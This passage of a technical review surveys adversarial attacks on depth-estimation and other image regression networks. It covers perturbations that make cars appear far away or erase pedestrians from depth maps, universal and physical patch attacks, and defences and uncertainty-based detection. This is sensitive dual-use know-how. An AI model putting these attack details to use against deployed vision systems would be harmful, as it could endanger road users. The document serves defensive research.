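At ε = 0.002, the attack still came within about 1% of the 5% targets and 3% of the 10% targets. But this ε is only half a brightness level in an 8-bit image. Saving the image in this usual format would round every change to either zero or a whole level, which would probably remove much of the perturbation's effect.

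With the largest budget, the attack could also make the whole scene appear 30% closer or farther with an error of about 1%, so a car at 20 m would appear at 14 m or 26 m. At a 45% shift, the average error was still below 2%, but results varied much more from image to image. With the smallest budget, the attack could shift the scene by at most about 15%.

The linear approximation describes some of this behaviour well. When Wong and colleagues added a quarter, half or three quarters of a perturbation, the depth map changed gradually from the original to the target. When they combined a perturbation that moved the scene 10% closer with one that moved it 10% farther, the prediction returned close to the original.

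### Where targeted attacks fail

Attacks cannot produce every target output. Wong and colleagues tried to make Monodepth2 return flipped versions of its own depth maps. Left-to-right flips worked, though they took about twice as much total perturbation as a 10% change in scale. Upside-down flips left an error of about 15% even at ε = 0.02, and parts of the cars and the road stayed at the bottom of the depth map.

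They suspected that the network had learned that nearby surfaces appear low in the image, and tested this by giving it unattacked photographs turned upside down. It still predicted short distances in the lower half, which now showed sky, and long distances in the upper half, which showed the road. In a test on only 20 images, attacks on a network trained on the indoor scenes of NYU Depth v2 flipped the predicted depth map more easily vertically than horizontally. Indoor layouts vary more, which probably made the network less likely to learn a fixed vertical order.

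Both the perturbation budget and what the network learned in training therefore limit the attack. The limit from training offers little protection, however, because the attacker can still make the network predict a different depth map that looks like an ordinary street. In another experiment, Wong and colleagues used the predicted depth map of a different KITTI scene as the target. The attacks removed cars from the predicted depth maps, added walls and vegetation along open streets, and turned a street with traffic into an empty road. A system that only checked whether a depth map looked like a plausible street would accept these results.

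### Moving or removing one object

Changing only one part of the scene was harder. Wong and colleagues used KITTI's labels to rescale only the pixels of one category. With a target change of 10%, the error was about 1% for vehicles and vegetation, but about 6% for people and for traffic signs and lights, where the attack fell well short of its aim. They attribute the difficulty to the network's use of context from the whole image, so changing one region also affects others.

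To remove an object, they filled its outline in the target map with depths interpolated from the surroundings. The attack made cyclists and pedestrians disappear from the depth map, leaving what looked like a clear road. Most of the perturbation, but not all, lay on the object. When they confined the perturbation to the object's outline, some objects vanished completely and others lost only their outer parts. When they allowed it only outside the outline, parts of the object still disappeared. A detector that looks for altered pixels on the affected object could therefore miss such an attack.

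Zhang and colleagues moved objects much farther, with a larger budget of 16/255. They trained four networks that differed only in the encoder, the part that turns the image into features, and attacked them on the 6,852 validation images of KITTI. The iterative attack took 20 steps of 1/255 each. In the targeted version, they tried to move cars, people and riders from less than 50 m away to 100 m.

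| Encoder | RMSE, clean | RMSE, FGSM | RMSE, iterative | Mean object depth, clean | Mean object depth, FGSM | Mean object depth, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.2 m | 11.5 m | 35.1 m | 20.8 m | 23.5 m | 72.3 m |
| VGG-16 | 4.4 m | 11.5 m | 37.4 m | 20.6 m | 24.6 m | 74.8 m |
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 m | 11.6 m | 42.3 m | 20.8 m | 25.3 m | 78.7 m |
| ResNet-101 | 4.7 m | 12.5 m | 25.3 m | 21.3 m | 31.1 m | 56.4 m |

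The often quoted shift from 20 m to 80 m is an average over all targeted objects for the most vulnerable of the four networks. In one example, the attacks changed the predicted depth of a black car from 11.4 m to as little as 4.4 m or as much as 80.8 m, while the predicted depth of a pole elsewhere in the image stayed the same.

FGSM roughly tripled the RMSE but moved the targeted objects by only 3 to 10 m, while the iterative attack moved them by 35 to 58 m with the same budget. A targeted attack has to change one object and preserve everything else, and a single gradient step from the clean image seems too crude for that. Testing a detector only on FGSM therefore gives little evidence of how well it would detect attacks that make one car appear far away.

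### One pattern for every image

Wong and colleagues concluded that their attacks posed little danger outside the laboratory, partly because nobody could compute them in real time. Universal perturbations avoid this problem because the attacker computes them beforehand. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, had made them for depth networks two years earlier, without using any depth labels.

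Their method, GD-UAP, doesn't try to increase the depth error directly. It starts with random noise, feeds this noise to the network as if it were an image, and adjusts it to produce the largest possible activations in the convolutional layers. With lᵢ(δ) for the activations of layer i when the input is the pattern δ, the loss is:

Loss = −log Π ‖lᵢ(δ)‖

Minimising this loss maximises the product of the activation sizes. When someone later adds the pattern to a real photograph, the extra activations distort the features that the following layers receive.

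The basic version needs no images at all. A second version adds the pattern to random noise with the average colour and brightness range of real photographs during the optimisation, and a third adds it to 10,000 KITTI images. Mopuri and colleagues tested all three, with a budget of 10/255, on Monodepth, the predecessor of Monodepth2, using 697 KITTI test images. The results for the version with a ResNet-50 encoder were:

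| Added to the image | Absolute relative error | RMSE | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.133 | 5.5 m | 83% |
| Random noise | 0.134 | 5.6 m | 83% |
| Pattern made without images | 0.201 | 6.6 m | 69% |
| Pattern made with matched noise | 0.319 | 9.1 m | 46% |
| Pattern made with KITTI images | 0.380 | 11.0 m | 71% |

Random noise had almost no effect, as expected mathematically for changes that mostly cancel. Two of the patterns raised the network's RMSE above 8.1 m, which is the RMSE of always predicting the average depth of the training set.

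The pattern made with KITTI images caused the largest RMSE but left 71% of pixels close to the truth, while the one made with matched noise affected many more pixels less severely. Mopuri and colleagues observed that the KITTI pattern often made the network miss nearby objects and predict a very large depth in their place. Averaging an uncertainty score over the whole image could easily hide an attack of this kind. An operator who relied on the share of accurate pixels would also wrongly judge the KITTI pattern to be the less dangerous one for a braking system.

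Zhang and colleagues trained universal patterns with a budget of 16/255 on 17,913 KITTI images. The strongest patterns designed against depth alone raised the RMSE from a little over 4 m to between 7.2 and 7.5 m. When the pattern also had to disrupt a segmentation network, the RMSE rose to between 8.6 and 9.8 m. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the segmentation task gives the attack additional information about objects. With one of the three optimisers, however, adding this task made the pattern less effective. An iterative attack computed for each image raised the RMSE to 42 m, far more than even the best universal pattern.

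### Transfer between networks

Wong and colleagues also gave the lack of transfer between networks as a reason for reassurance. They made perturbations for Monodepth, Monodepth2 and PackNet, a network with three-dimensional convolutions, and found that each perturbation generally failed to produce the target when applied to the other networks. Between the two Monodepth networks, which have similar designs, transfer became even weaker as the budget grew. They suggest that larger perturbations fit one network too closely.

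Zhang and colleagues' results are less reassuring for untargeted attacks. An iterative perturbation made for one of their four networks raised the RMSE of the others from between 4.2 and 4.7 m on clean images to between 6.3 and 16.0 m. This is still serious, though far below the 25 to 42 m on the network it was made for. Targeted attacks lost most of their effect on a second network, leaving the attacker little control over its predicted depths. Objects that averaged about 21 m on clean images were placed at between 23 and 27 m by the second network in eleven of the twelve pairings, and at 34 m in the other.

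A perturbation computed on several networks at once does not have to transfer from one to another. When Wong and colleagues optimised a single perturbation for both Monodepth networks, it fooled each network as effectively as a perturbation made for that network alone, at every budget. Summing two separately made perturbations also worked at the smallest budget but became less effective at larger ones.

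Both results are relevant to whether the members of a deep ensemble would disagree under attack. Weak transfer makes disagreement more likely when the attacker has access to only one member. But members that share an architecture may be more alike than the networks in these transfer tests, so attacks may transfer better between them.

An attacker who has access to every ensemble member can shift their predictions together and keep disagreement low. Wong and colleagues did not compute disagreement, but their joint attack succeeded, which makes this case realistic for at least two similar networks.

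### Depth heads on foundation models

Many current depth models reuse a foundation model, a large network trained once on a broad collection of images, and add a small depth head that turns its features into distances. The foundation model, or backbone, is often DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta trained on unlabeled images and whose weights are public. Developers often keep these weights fixed, or frozen, and use the same backbone for classification, segmentation and depth.

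An attacker can therefore download the backbone and compute its gradients without access to the product that uses it. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, tested how much damage such an attacker can do. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on every other. One version of their attack perturbs the image to change the last layer's attention weights as much as possible. Another does the same to the embedding, the vector of features that the backbone passes on, and a third combines the two. None of them uses the depth head or any depth labels.

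They compared these with PGD aimed directly at the depth head's output. All attacks had a budget of 8/255 and used images from NYU Depth v2. The columns give the RMSE for a small and a medium DINOv2 backbone.

| Attack | Small backbone (ViT-S) | Medium backbone (ViT-B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 m | 0.46 m |
| PGD on the depth output | 2.60 m | 2.74 m |
| Attention only | 1.50 m | 1.35 m |
| Embedding only | 1.44 m | 1.07 m |
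| Attention and embedding | 1.46 m | 1.34 m |

Giving the attacker access to the depth head roughly doubled the damage, but attacking the attention weights alone still tripled the error. Silva and colleagues note that depth depends on spatial relations between parts of the image, which may be why disturbing attention did more harm here than disturbing the embedding. The same perturbation can also affect other tasks that use the backbone.

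Sharing a frozen backbone could also weaken uncertainty estimates. If an ensemble consists of several depth heads on one backbone, every head receives the same distorted features, so the heads may well make similar errors. Training separate backbones would avoid this but lose much of the saving that makes foundation models attractive.

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, found even larger errors with a smaller budget. They also attacked a depth head on the small DINOv2 backbone with images from NYU Depth v2, using a budget of 3/255, 50 gradient steps, and RMSE as the loss. PGD raised the RMSE from 0.55 m to 6.41 m, which is large enough to make a depth map of an ordinary room useless.

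The errors in the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the experiments differ in the attack loss and the optimisation settings, and possibly in the depth head. The result therefore doesn't mean that smaller budgets do more damage. Both experiments show that modern pretraining has not removed the vulnerability. A larger backbone may not help either. In an image retrieval task, Belousov and colleagues attacked three DINOv2 models with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, and retrieval failed almost completely for all three.

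### What defences recover

A defence can try to restore the correct depth without first checking for an attack. The simplest way is to blur the image, which weakens the fine patterns that attacks often rely on. When Wong and colleagues blurred their attacked KITTI images, perturbations with a budget of 0.02 still brought the predicted depth to within about 3% of a target that was 10% closer or farther. Without the blur, a budget of 0.002 achieved the same accuracy. The blur therefore forced the attacker to use ten times the budget, but most people would still not notice a perturbation of that size.

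They also tried adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data. They trained Monodepth2 to return the same depth map for a perturbed image as for the original. The attack then missed its 10% targets by about 5% at the largest budget, so the training removed roughly half of the intended shift. Adversarial training is a poor fit for frozen foundation models because it changes the network's weights, and retraining a large backbone takes a lot of compute.

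Belousov and colleagues therefore alter the image before it reaches the network. They use Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique that reduces the number of colour levels. It rounds each pixel to the nearest permitted level and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels not yet processed, so average brightness stays roughly the same. A small perturbation may disappear in the rounding or change into a different pattern.

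They tested dithering against three attacks. PGD and MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that accumulates gradients over several steps, do not account for defences. The third, the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), averages gradients over copies of the image with randomly altered blocks, so that the perturbation is more likely to survive processing. The table gives the RMSE in metres.

| Processing before the network | Clean | PGD | MI-FGSM | SIA |
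|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 6.28 | 4.11 |
| JPEG compression | 0.57 | 1.41 | 2.21 | 3.62 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Strong denoising with a diffusion model | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Dithering, 20 levels | 0.52 | 2.56 | 4.37 | 3.90 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, then blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

With three levels per colour channel, dithering removed nearly all of the damage from PGD and raised the clean error by only 4 cm. Twenty levels preserved the clean image better but left most of the attack in place. A blur alone was also very effective, which suggests that much of the attack lay in fine detail. SIA did less damage than PGD to the undefended network but more to almost every defended one, so ranking attacks by the damage they do to an undefended model can be misleading.

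These attacks were designed without knowledge of the dithering, and Belousov and colleagues then tested an attacker who had it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack computes gradients as if the rounding step left the image unchanged. This raised the RMSE under SIA from 0.87 to 0.96 m with three-level dithering and from 1.72 to 1.96 m with five levels. When a blur followed the dithering, the RMSE hardly changed, and Belousov and colleagues conclude that the combination withstands an informed attacker.

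That conclusion seems too strong. The informed attack, as described, accounts for the rounding but not the blur, although a blur has an exact gradient that an attacker could easily use. The informed attack also barely improved on the original SIA when images were blurred but not dithered, where knowledge of rounding is irrelevant. The approximate gradient also sometimes worked very badly. When the attack rounded the image at every step, the undefended classifier kept 91.6% accuracy, compared with 0.4% under the ordinary attack. An attack that computed gradients through the blur might recover much of the lost effect.

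*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* shifts the image by a few pixels in different directions, computes the network's features for each copy, realigns the features and averages them. The perturbation was optimised for one exact position, so its effects on the shifted copies partly cancel. If the effects on N copies were unrelated, the average effect would shrink by a factor of √N. Shifts of up to one pixel need nine copies and shifts of up to three pixels need 49, so the defence increases computation considerably.

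In the best of several settings for monocular depth, the method removed 68.3% of the increase in squared relative error caused by the attack. If an attack had raised this error from 1 to 11, for example, the defence would bring it down to about 4.2, so the remaining error is still substantial. The paper also tests classification against a fully informed attacker, who computes gradients through every shifted copy. On an adversarially trained network, the defence raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.4% to 55.2%. The informed attack reduced it to 52.4%, which left about two thirds of the gain. This test is stricter than the one for dithering.

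Processing the image may improve the depth map, but none of these defences alerts the operator that someone attacked the camera or that the remaining error may be unusually large.

### Stereo matching and optical flow

Other regression tasks show the same vulnerability. Stereo matching estimates depth from two cameras side by side. For each point in the left image, the network finds the matching point in the right image and returns the horizontal offset between them, called disparity. Depth is the focal length times the distance between the cameras, divided by the disparity. If that product is 400 pixel-metres, a disparity of 20 pixels gives a depth of 20 m, and underestimating the disparity by three pixels gives 23.5 m.

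Stereo networks might be harder to attack than single-image networks, since geometry determines the depth. Most earlier attacks on stereo networks avoided this difficulty by changing the two images independently, which no real object could do. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, instead placed the same patch at matching positions in both images. They optimised patches on each of nine stereo networks and applied them to the other eight, giving 72 pairings. The patches transferred poorly in at least 85% of the pairings, whichever stage of the network the attack targeted.

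Many stereo networks also produce a natural measure of uncertainty, because they assign a probability to every possible disparity and return the average. One of the attacks by Liu and colleagues spreads this probability over several distant values. If a network gives equal probability to disparities of 20 and 60 pixels, it returns 40, which matches neither. Checking the spread of the distribution would probably reveal this attack. Another of their attacks only increases the error of the final disparity, and the probability could shift to a wrong value without spreading out.

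The test-time defence based on shifted copies undid up to 71.9% of the attack's damage in stereo matching but at most 29.2% in optical flow, where the error is the distance between a pixel's predicted and true motion. Good results on depth may therefore not carry over to other tasks.

### Physical attacks

An attacker who cannot alter the digital image has to change what the camera sees. The attacks described so far make tiny changes across the whole image and need exact control over every pixel. A physical attack usually makes a large, visible change to a small part of the scene, and it has to work across different distances, angles and lighting. Kusakabe and colleagues, for example, included the real projector and camera when they optimised their projected light.

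Liu and colleagues found that patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly and lost most of their effect outdoors. Their alternative, PatchHunter, searches about 44,000 combinations of simple visual properties, such as shape, colour, repetition and sharpness. It uses reinforcement learning to propose patterns and learn from the resulting errors, without access to the network's gradients. The most effective patterns had many holes, repeated blocks and sharp texture. Repeated blocks probably disrupt stereo matching because one block in the left image resembles several in the right.

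The patches were tested on KITTI images, in a driving simulator and on a real unmanned vehicle with a stereo camera. Even under difficult conditions such as low light, more than 40% of the evaluated pixels had a disparity error above both three pixels and 5% of the true value. Patches optimised pixel by pixel had almost no effect. The evaluation counted only pixels on the patch, not the whole depth map.

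The main measurements in this trial are disparity error and transfer between networks, not uncertainty. Uncertainty results from whole-image attacks are a poor substitute, because a large patch with repeated holes looks much less like the training images than a photograph altered by a few brightness levels. Epistemic uncertainty might therefore rise more for the patch, but it might also rise for an unusual fence or a harmless advertisement.

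## Experiments on whether uncertainty rises under attack

Three studies with comparable designs attacked depth networks and measured how the predicted uncertainty changed. Their results differ for evidential regression. Amini and colleagues found that its uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack, Nair and colleagues found only a small rise, and Baumann and colleagues found no marked change.

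### Three studies of indoor depth

All three groups trained U-Nets on about 27,000 images from NYU Depth v2. A U-Net is a convolutional network that condenses an image into a small set of features and then expands them to full size, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The groups attacked test images with FGSM at increasing ε and recorded the error and entropy of the predictions. They also tested the networks on a natural shift, using photographs from ApolloScape, a dataset of outdoor driving scenes.

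Amini and colleagues trained each type of model three times. Under attack, the errors of the evidential network, the ensembles and the dropout networks all increased. The distribution of the evidential network's entropy over the test images shifted steadily upwards as ε grew. In the test image they show in detail, uncertainty grew in the same places as the error. The evidential network's entropy was clearly higher on ApolloScape than on indoor images, and the network did about as well there as the ensembles and dropout.

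The camera that recorded NYU Depth v2 returns no depth for some pixels. Amini and colleagues filled in the missing values before training. To study how faulty labels affect uncertainty, Nair and colleagues trained on labels with simulated camera faults and tested on clean ones. They compared evidential regression with networks that output the variance of a normal (Gaussian) or Laplace distribution. Under attack, entropy rose less for the evidential network than for the Gaussian and Laplace networks. Only the Laplace network clearly separated the outdoor images of ApolloScape from indoor images.

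Baumann and colleagues filled the holes as Amini and colleagues did. Their own model is a multiple-input multiple-output (MIMO) U-Net with two subnetworks, which have separate first and last layers but share the middle ones. During training, each subnetwork receives a different image and predicts its depth map. At test time, both receive the same image, and their disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This takes a single pass of 4 milliseconds, compared with 14 milliseconds for an ensemble of five.

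| Study | Estimator | FGSM budget ε | Error under attack | Uncertainty under attack | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | Evidential | Increasing | Rises | Rises steadily | Clearly higher |
| Nair and colleagues | Evidential | Increasing | Rises | Smallest rise | Least separation |
| Nair and colleagues | Gaussian | Increasing | Rises | Rises, but varies widely at small ε | Not clearly separated |
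| Nair and colleagues | Laplace | Increasing | Rises | Rises | Clearly higher |
| Baumann and colleagues | Evidential | 0, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.02, 0.07, 0.09 | No marked change | Slightly higher (epistemic) |
| Baumann and colleagues | MIMO | 0, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.08, 0.11 | Rises | Higher |
| Baumann and colleagues | Ensemble of five | 0, 0.02, 0.04 | Not stated | Rises | Higher |

The numbers in the table are mean absolute errors under FGSM. The perturbation is not random, although the papers also call it "noise". The errors are on a scale proportional to inverse depth, so they do not convert directly into metres. The MIMO network's clean error is 0.01 in the attack test but 0.020 in the same paper's main results, so the attack may have multiplied its error by about four rather than eight.

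The evidential network's error also grew more than fourfold, while its uncertainty hardly changed. An uncertainty threshold low enough to catch most attacks would probably also have flagged many clean images.

### Why the evidential results disagree

Faulty training labels could explain the small rise that Nair and colleagues found. In a separate test on one-dimensional data, they added outliers to the training points, up to 50% of the original dataset, and the evidential uncertainty became unreliable at 10%. Training on depth labels with simulated faults also increased the evidential network's RMSE considerably. But Baumann and colleagues used the cleaned labels and found an even weaker response, so label noise cannot be the whole explanation. Attacking the depth networks that Nair and colleagues trained on clean labels would have isolated the effect of label noise, but they report only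 the RMSE and a score for the prediction intervals of those networks.

The weight λ of the training penalty is a more likely cause. The penalty reduces the evidence where the network makes errors. Amini and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for depth and 0.01 for a one-dimensional curve. When they lowered λ on the curve, the uncertainty outside the training range fell towards zero. They name tuning λ as one of the method's main limitations. Neither of the other two papers states the λ it used for depth. If λ was too low, that could have produced the weak response to both FGSM and ApolloScape.

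Evidence from classification also suggests that the penalty matters. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) attacked evidential classifiers with FGSM at several strengths of a similar penalty. Adversarial training of these classifiers was sensitive to the penalty's strength and could become ineffective. But evidential classifiers use a different distribution and loss, so their best settings do not carry over to depth estimation.

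The implementations also differed. Baumann and colleagues took their evidential loss from software for predicting molecular properties. They started with a learning rate of 0.0001 and halved it every 20 epochs, whereas Amini and colleagues used 0.00005. These settings could matter because Meinert and colleagues found that the number of virtual observations ν depends on how quickly the network learned each part of the data.

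The accuracy of the trained networks suggests that the evidential training did turn out differently in the two studies. Amini and colleagues' evidential network had an RMSE of 0.024, almost the same as the 0.023 of their five-member ensemble. Baumann and colleagues' evidential network had an RMSE of 0.037, about a fifth worse than the 0.031 of their ensemble. These results don't show which setting caused the difference.

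Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Nair and colleagues trained each model three times and found that the evidential network's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matched its actual errors, varied widely between runs. They took this as a sign of unreliable learning. If the response to attacks varies as much, studies with only a few runs each could easily get different results.

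### Which uncertainty the studies measured

Baumann and colleagues plotted two kinds of entropy for ApolloScape. The combined entropy, which includes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, was higher on the driving scenes for every method, but the evidential network's epistemic entropy separated the two datasets only modestly. Whether evidential regression detected the natural shift therefore depends partly on the choice of entropy.

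In the formulas for evidential uncertainty, the epistemic variance is a fraction 1/(1 + ν) of the combined variance. If the combined entropy rose more than the epistemic entropy, that fraction must have fallen, so ν must have risen. The network would then have assigned more virtual observations to outdoor scenes, which it had never seen, than to indoor ones, although ν is intended to be lower for unfamiliar scenes.

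The Gaussian and Laplace networks of Nair and colleagues do not estimate epistemic uncertainty, so their entropy comes entirely from the predicted variance, which is aleatoric. In this experiment, that aleatoric uncertainty rose more than the evidential estimate, although Kendall and Gal considered aleatoric uncertainty unsuitable for recognising unfamiliar images. The result does not refute their argument, because the networks have no training labels for unfamiliar images, and their predicted variance may happen to rise on one set of them and fall on another.

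Averaging entropy instead of standard deviation also changes how much each pixel counts. For a normal distribution, entropy equals the logarithm of the standard deviation plus a constant. Doubling the standard deviation of one pixel therefore adds the same amount to the average whether it goes from 1 cm to 2 cm or from 1 m to 2 m. If an attack makes the standard deviation ten times larger on 2% of the pixels, the average entropy rises by 0.02 × ln 10, or 0.046. Increasing the standard deviation of every pixel by just under 5% has the same effect. Averaging the entropy can therefore hide an attack on a single object even more easily than averaging the standard deviation.

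Differences in λ and in the choice of measure seem the most likely causes of the conflicting results, but only a study that varies them one at a time could confirm this. Until then, the rise that Amini and colleagues observed is best treated as a property of their trained networks, not of evidential regression in general. The evidence that disagreement between networks rises under FGSM is somewhat more consistent, since Baumann and colleagues found this rise in both the MIMO network and the ensemble.

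### What a rising curve leaves open

Amini and colleagues ran their attack experiment to show that uncertainty increases on perturbed images, and they state that its purpose "is not to propose a defense" against state-of-the-art attacks. When a reviewer raised the choice of attack, they replied that testing further attacks would be out of scope and described FGSM as a basic method. Yet their paper later describes the approach as "capable of detecting OOD and adversarial data", and the abstract by Nair and colleagues claims better detection of adversarial attacks. The experiments support the more modest claim that uncertainty increases on perturbed images.

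FGSM is a weak attack, and an iterative attack with the same budget did far more damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. FGSM may also be unusually easy to detect. If it raises the likelihood loss, its single step can increase the predicted variance, whereas later steps of PGD can reduce that variance. The effect of the first step could explain the rise that Nair and colleagues found for the Gaussian and Laplace networks.

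Whether the attacks also targeted the predicted uncertainty depends on whether they raised the likelihood loss or only the depth error, and their descriptions leave this open. Baumann and colleagues also do not say whether they computed the gradient for the ensemble on one network or on the average of all five. This matters because an attack on one network can produce a lot of disagreement between the networks, which an attack on the average avoids.

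A shift in average uncertainty does not determine the detection rate either. Suppose the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the threshold flags 5% of clean images.

| Rise in the average score, in standard deviations | AUROC | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% |

All three rises in uncertainty would probably be visible in a plot, but the smallest gives a nearly useless detector. Amini and colleagues correctly told a reviewer that the AUROC can be calculated from their cumulative curves. But an operator who reads only that such a curve "steadily shifts" cannot tell how many attacks the detector would catch.

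The test of natural shift was also easy, because the rooms in NYU Depth v2 differ from the streets in ApolloScape in lighting, colour, layout and range of distances. A simple program that looked for sky at the top of the image could probably separate them fairly well. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence of how a network would respond to a new building or another camera. But if the Gaussian and evidential networks of Nair and colleagues could not clearly separate rooms from streets, they would probably do no better on smaller changes.

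The three studies compare attacked images with clean ones and driving scenes with indoor scenes, but none compares attacked images with driving scenes. Where entropy rose for both attacked images and driving scenes, as it did for the evidential network of Amini and colleagues, a single threshold could flag both but not tell them apart.

Baumann and colleagues also tested their MIMO network on a task with a more realistic natural shift. The network estimated how green the vegetation is at each point from satellite radar images. In an image of Dubai from July 2019, interference from other radio transmitters had left bright squares. Epistemic uncertainty and error both rose in the affected areas.

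### Interval neural networks for image reconstruction

In image reconstruction, a second regression task, the network receives a degraded image and predicts the correct brightness of every pixel. Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020) compared Monte Carlo dropout, a variance output and their own method, the interval neural network, in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*. They used two tasks, removing noise from photographs and reconstructing computed tomography (CT) scans that were missing a 30° range of viewing angles.

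An interval neural network starts from a finished network and replaces its weights with ranges, so that a weight of 0.50 might become the range from 0.48 to 0.53. The output for each pixel then becomes a range too, which always contains the original prediction. Its width serves as the uncertainty. With u for the upper limit, l for the lower limit and y for the true value, training adjusts the ranges to minimise the sum over all pixels of:

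max(y − u, 0)² + max(l − y, 0)² + β(u − l)

The first two terms penalise true values that fall outside the range, and the third keeps the range narrow. The original weights stay the same, so the method works on networks already in use.

*Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty* (Oala, Heiß and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound from this loss. If training has reached a minimum, the true value has a probability of at least 1 − 1/k of lying within the range widened by kβ on each side. For β = 0.001 and k = 20, at least 95% of true values lie within 0.02 of the range, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The bound applies to images that resemble the training data, as Oala and colleagues point out, so it guarantees nothing for attacked images.

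The width may still respond to an attack. In the first layer with weight ranges, if all inputs are positive, each input is multiplied by the width of its weight range, and the sum of these products plus the width of the bias range is the width of the output before the activation function. Larger inputs to the layer therefore give wider outputs. An attack that strongly increases the activations would raise the uncertainty, but one that changes their pattern without making them larger might not.

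Macdonald and colleagues used a stronger attack than FGSM. They chose a target image that matched the network's own output except in a random square of 50 by 50 pixels. In the photographs they added noise to this square, and in the CT scans they subtracted 1.5 times the average brightness. An iterative optimiser called L-BFGS then searched for an input that produced the target. For the photographs, the search also penalised the size of the perturbation. The CT attack had no penalty, but they still describe the changes as almost imperceptible.

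They correlated each pixel's change in uncertainty with its change in output. In a second test, they inserted unusual content instead of an attack, giving half of each photograph a different kind of noise and placing the outline of a dove in each CT scan. They then correlated the change in uncertainty with a map of the altered area.

| Estimator | Photographs, attack | Photographs, unusual noise | CT, attack | CT, dove |
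|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Variance output | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

The variance output and the interval network both located the attack's changes to the photographs fairly well. Dropout did not, which fits the expectation that passes through one set of weights respond similarly to a perturbation. All three methods also responded to harmless unusual content. The attack and unusual-content columns use different reference maps, so comparing their numbers does not show which kind of change a method responds to more strongly.

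These correlations measure how well changes in uncertainty match the location of the damage. Calculating those changes requires the clean image, which an operator who sees only the attacked image does not have. The measure also uses the absolute size of the change, so a pixel whose uncertainty fell counts as much as one whose uncertainty rose. A high correlation can therefore occur even when average uncertainty falls under attack, and an alarm triggered by high uncertainty would miss that case.

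Another weakness of the comparison between methods is that Macdonald and colleagues used the variance for dropout and the variance output, but the width of the range for interval networks. Width is measured in units of brightness, like the change in the output, while variance is measured in squared units, which can lower a linear correlation. Oala and colleagues took the square root of the variance for both alternatives and still reported that interval networks improved detection on CT scans for all the failures they considered, including attacks. The advantage on CT scans is therefore unlikely to have come only from the choice of units.

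*Interval Neural Networks* (2020), which introduced the method, warns that other uncertainty scores can stop reflecting the network's behaviour when someone perturbs its input. Dropout's low correlation on attacked photographs is an example, although the variance output did well in the same test.

### The missing tests with PGD

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to attack an image regression model with PGD and report how well the model's predictive uncertainty separates attacked images from clean ones. Relevant work may exist under other names, but such a test has not become standard. Macdonald and colleagues use an iterative attack, so the evidence on regression is not limited to FGSM, but they do not report a detection rate.

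PGD tests of uncertainty are common for classifiers. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024), for example, tested detection twice, once assuming that attacked images have higher uncertainty and once assuming that they have lower uncertainty. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) used 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. For an adversarially trained classifier, the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones was 0.87 on clean images, 0.85 on naturally corrupted ones and 0.78 under attack, so uncertainty still helped to identify errors under PGD, but less well. Identifying errors is a different task from identifying attacked images, because the classifier still labels many attacked images correctly.

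A comparable depth experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could attack the same U-Nets using PGD with several budgets and step counts, once to increase the depth error and once to increase the likelihood loss. They could then report each estimator's AUROC and its detection rate at 5% false alarms. This would also show whether FGSM results overstate how well uncertainty detects attacks.

### A complete detector for segmentation

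The closest available example of a complete detector is for semantic segmentation, which, like depth estimation, produces an output for every pixel. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2024) tests this detector on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, and Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs.

Their detector uses only the class probabilities that the segmentation network returns. For each pixel, it calculates three measures of uncertainty: the entropy, the total probability of all classes other than the predicted one, and how close the probability of the second most likely class is to that of the first. It averages each measure over the image, and does the same for the probability of each class. A small classifier then uses these averages to decide whether the image is adversarial.

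Maag and Fischer compared four versions of the detector. The simplest sets a threshold on the average entropy. Two others learn the normal range of the features from clean images and flag anything outside it. The fourth is a logistic regression trained on clean images and on images attacked with a weak iterative version of FGSM. They tested the regression on other attacks because an operator usually doesn't know which attack will be used.

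Detection accuracy varied a lot between attacks, reaching 100% at best. One attack removed all people from the predicted map of a street and left the rest unchanged. It raised the share of wrong pixels only from 7% to about 15%, yet the logistic regression detected it with 96.9% accuracy. For targeted versions of FGSM, every detector was more than 80% accurate.

Untargeted iterative FGSM, which is very similar to PGD, did much more damage than single-step FGSM but was harder to detect. The attacked network often assigned large connected areas to a few wrong classes with low uncertainty. Greater damage therefore does not reliably make an attack easier to detect from uncertainty.

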